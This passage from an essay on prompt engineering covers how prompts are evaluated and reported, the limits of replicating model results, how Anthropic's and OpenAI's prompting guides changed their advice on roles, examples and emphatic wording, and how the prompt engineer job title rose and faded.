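2. Have at least two people judge a sample of outputs independently, discuss their disagreements and refine the criteria until they agree well enough.
3. Only then revise the prompt, with the same people judging each version.
4. Ideally, have different people check the final version on new data.

In one trial, a model had to reword questions from TruthfulQA. The judges needed three rounds to settle what counted as "relevant" and "diverse". About half of the first prompt's outputs met the standard, and at least 80% did after revisions to the prompt. The procedure makes it harder to change the standard to suit the results. Showing which revision helped, or why, would require changing one thing at a time.

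Other proposals concern what researchers should report. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks them to state which prompt they used with which version of a model, and at least to summarize how the prompts evolved. Lin would also have them report the tools and other software around the model. In a survey for *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), 87 of 89 participants called it essential to name the model, but they generally considered an account of how prompts were tested and revised a bonus. Without that account, readers can't tell how many prompts the researchers tried before choosing the one they reported.

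Even a complete report won't let someone else reproduce the same text, since a model's output can vary from run to run. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) therefore calls for a similar distribution of results over repeated runs. Researchers set a margin in advance, such as two standard deviations. If the original runs averaged 82% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a new average of 80% would count as a replication and 78% would not. A drawback is that noisy studies become easier to replicate, since with a standard deviation of 5 points, anything from 72% to 92% would pass.

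The analysis can be fragile as well. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they answered, but the full ranking didn't hold up when the researchers checked it in the same way. Other results depended on choices they hadn't documented, such as how long to wait before counting a slow model as unavailable.

Companies control some of the conditions for replication. They retire old models, as Anthropic has done with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out temperature settings and requests for token probabilities, because the new models don't support them. Outsiders studying these models therefore lack two tools that hobbyists relied on in 2020 to check their explanations of GPT-3.

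### What beginners did

Prompting knowledge also had to reach people who had never read Gwern's page. In 2023, J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched ten people with little prompting experience try to improve a cooking chatbot built on GPT-3. They fixed problems as they arose, didn't test their changes systematically, and drew broad conclusions from a single success or failure. They expected the chatbot to take instructions as a person would, so they tended to tell it what to do instead of showing it examples, even though examples often worked better.

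Ten people are too few to show how common these habits are, but early experts had some of them too, as their single screenshots show. Beginners' instinct to treat the model like a person is a better guide now than it was in 2023, because companies have trained models to follow ordinary instructions. Anthropic now tells users to think of Claude as a "brilliant but new employee" and to check a prompt by asking whether a colleague could follow it.

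### What the official guides kept

The model makers' guides are now the main source of standard advice on prompting. They contain few measurements, and the companies have products to sell, so the guides are better evidence of what the companies recommend than of what works.

The guides still include roles but make more modest claims for them. An older Anthropic page, in a copy from November 2025, called role prompting "the most powerful way" to use a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The page said roles would improve accuracy in fields like law and finance, and it compared two reviews of a software contract as an example. With a plain prompt, Claude called the agreement standard, but as the "General Counsel of a Fortune 500 tech company" it advised against signing. The second prompt also explained that the software was for core infrastructure and asked for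 a professional opinion, so the example can't show what the role contributed.

Anthropic's current guide says only that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone". This is much closer to what the controlled studies found.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reported that role definitions had returned to the top of OpenAI's suggested prompt structure, where OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* had also put them in 2025. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, the role is one or two sentences about the model's function, context and job, which reads more like a job description than a claim that the model is brilliant.

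AI companies give different advice about including examples in prompts. Anthropic calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and says they improve accuracy. Airoldi's *Google Gemini Prompting Guide Analysis* reports that Google's guide recommended always including them. For its early reasoning models, OpenAI advised developers to try a prompt without examples first, as quoted by Willison. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* (2026) says to keep examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness.

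OpenAI reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% in a sample of its own coding tests and cut the number of tokens by 41% to 66%. But the leaner prompts trimmed repeated instructions and tool descriptions as well as examples, so these figures don't isolate the effect of removing examples.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both turned against emphatic wording, at least in principle. In 2025, Anthropic suggested encouraging Claude 4 models with "Don't hold back. Give it your all." In its current guide, it advises developers to replace "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" with "Use this tool when" for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, because the stronger wording may make them use the tool too often. OpenAI said in its GPT-4.1 guide that capitals, bribes and tips were generally unnecessary, and in its GPT-5.5 guide it reserves words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules with no exceptions.

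The companies don't entirely follow this advice themselves. A sample prompt in the GPT-4.1 guide includes a warning about the "NUMBER ONE failure mode", and one in Anthropic's current guide ends with "critical that you think outside the box!" Emphasis apparently still affects how strictly a model follows an instruction, which is different from making its answers more accurate.

Developers used to be able to write the first words of Claude's reply and let the model continue, much as GPT-3 users typed "A:" after a question. Anthropic withdrew this technique starting with the Claude 4.6 models, and such requests now return an error. Anthropic says that clear instructions are now enough in most cases.

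The guides have also become more specific. Anthropic links to nine guides for particular models and warns readers to test a technique measured on one model before using it on another. OpenAI gives similar advice, since even two versions of the same model can respond differently to a prompt. Developers therefore get a list of techniques to try and have to find out for themselves which ones work.

### The prompt engineer

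For a short time, prompting looked like a profession. In early 2023, Anthropic advertised for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at a salary of up to $335,000, and the press took this as the start of a boom. Some of the people companies hired to attack their own models were also called prompt engineers.

The boom in prompt engineering jobs was mostly a boom in interest. According to data from the job site Indeed, published by The Wall Street Journal in 2025, searches for the role rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then settled at 20 to 30. When Microsoft surveyed 31,000 workers in 31 countries, prompt engineer came second to last among the new roles companies were considering. An Vu and Jonas Oppenlaender found only 72 postings for prompt engineers among 20,662 job postings on LinkedIn, or about 0.35%.

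These figures show that the title was rare, but not that the work disappeared. Searches measure job seekers' curiosity, and a count of titles misses programmers, lawyers and marketers who write prompts as part of another job. It makes sense for the work to move to them because, as *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) points out, people who know a subject are better at supplying the right context and noticing errors.

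In mid-2025, Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, and Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, helped popularize another name, "context engineering". It means choosing everything a model receives, including documents, tool descriptions and the record of earlier work as well as the instructions. That November, Anthropic (2025) described prompt engineering as an "essential building block" of context engineering.

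The new name reflects a real change. Some current models accept a million tokens, hundreds of times as many as GPT-3 did, and may work on one task for hours, so there is far more to select. But the activity is older than the name. In 2020, AI Dungeon's software already controlled how much of a story went to GPT-3, and OpenAI's general guide still includes document retrieval under prompt engineering. Holtzman and Tan's complaint about renaming fits this case better than it fits in-context learning.
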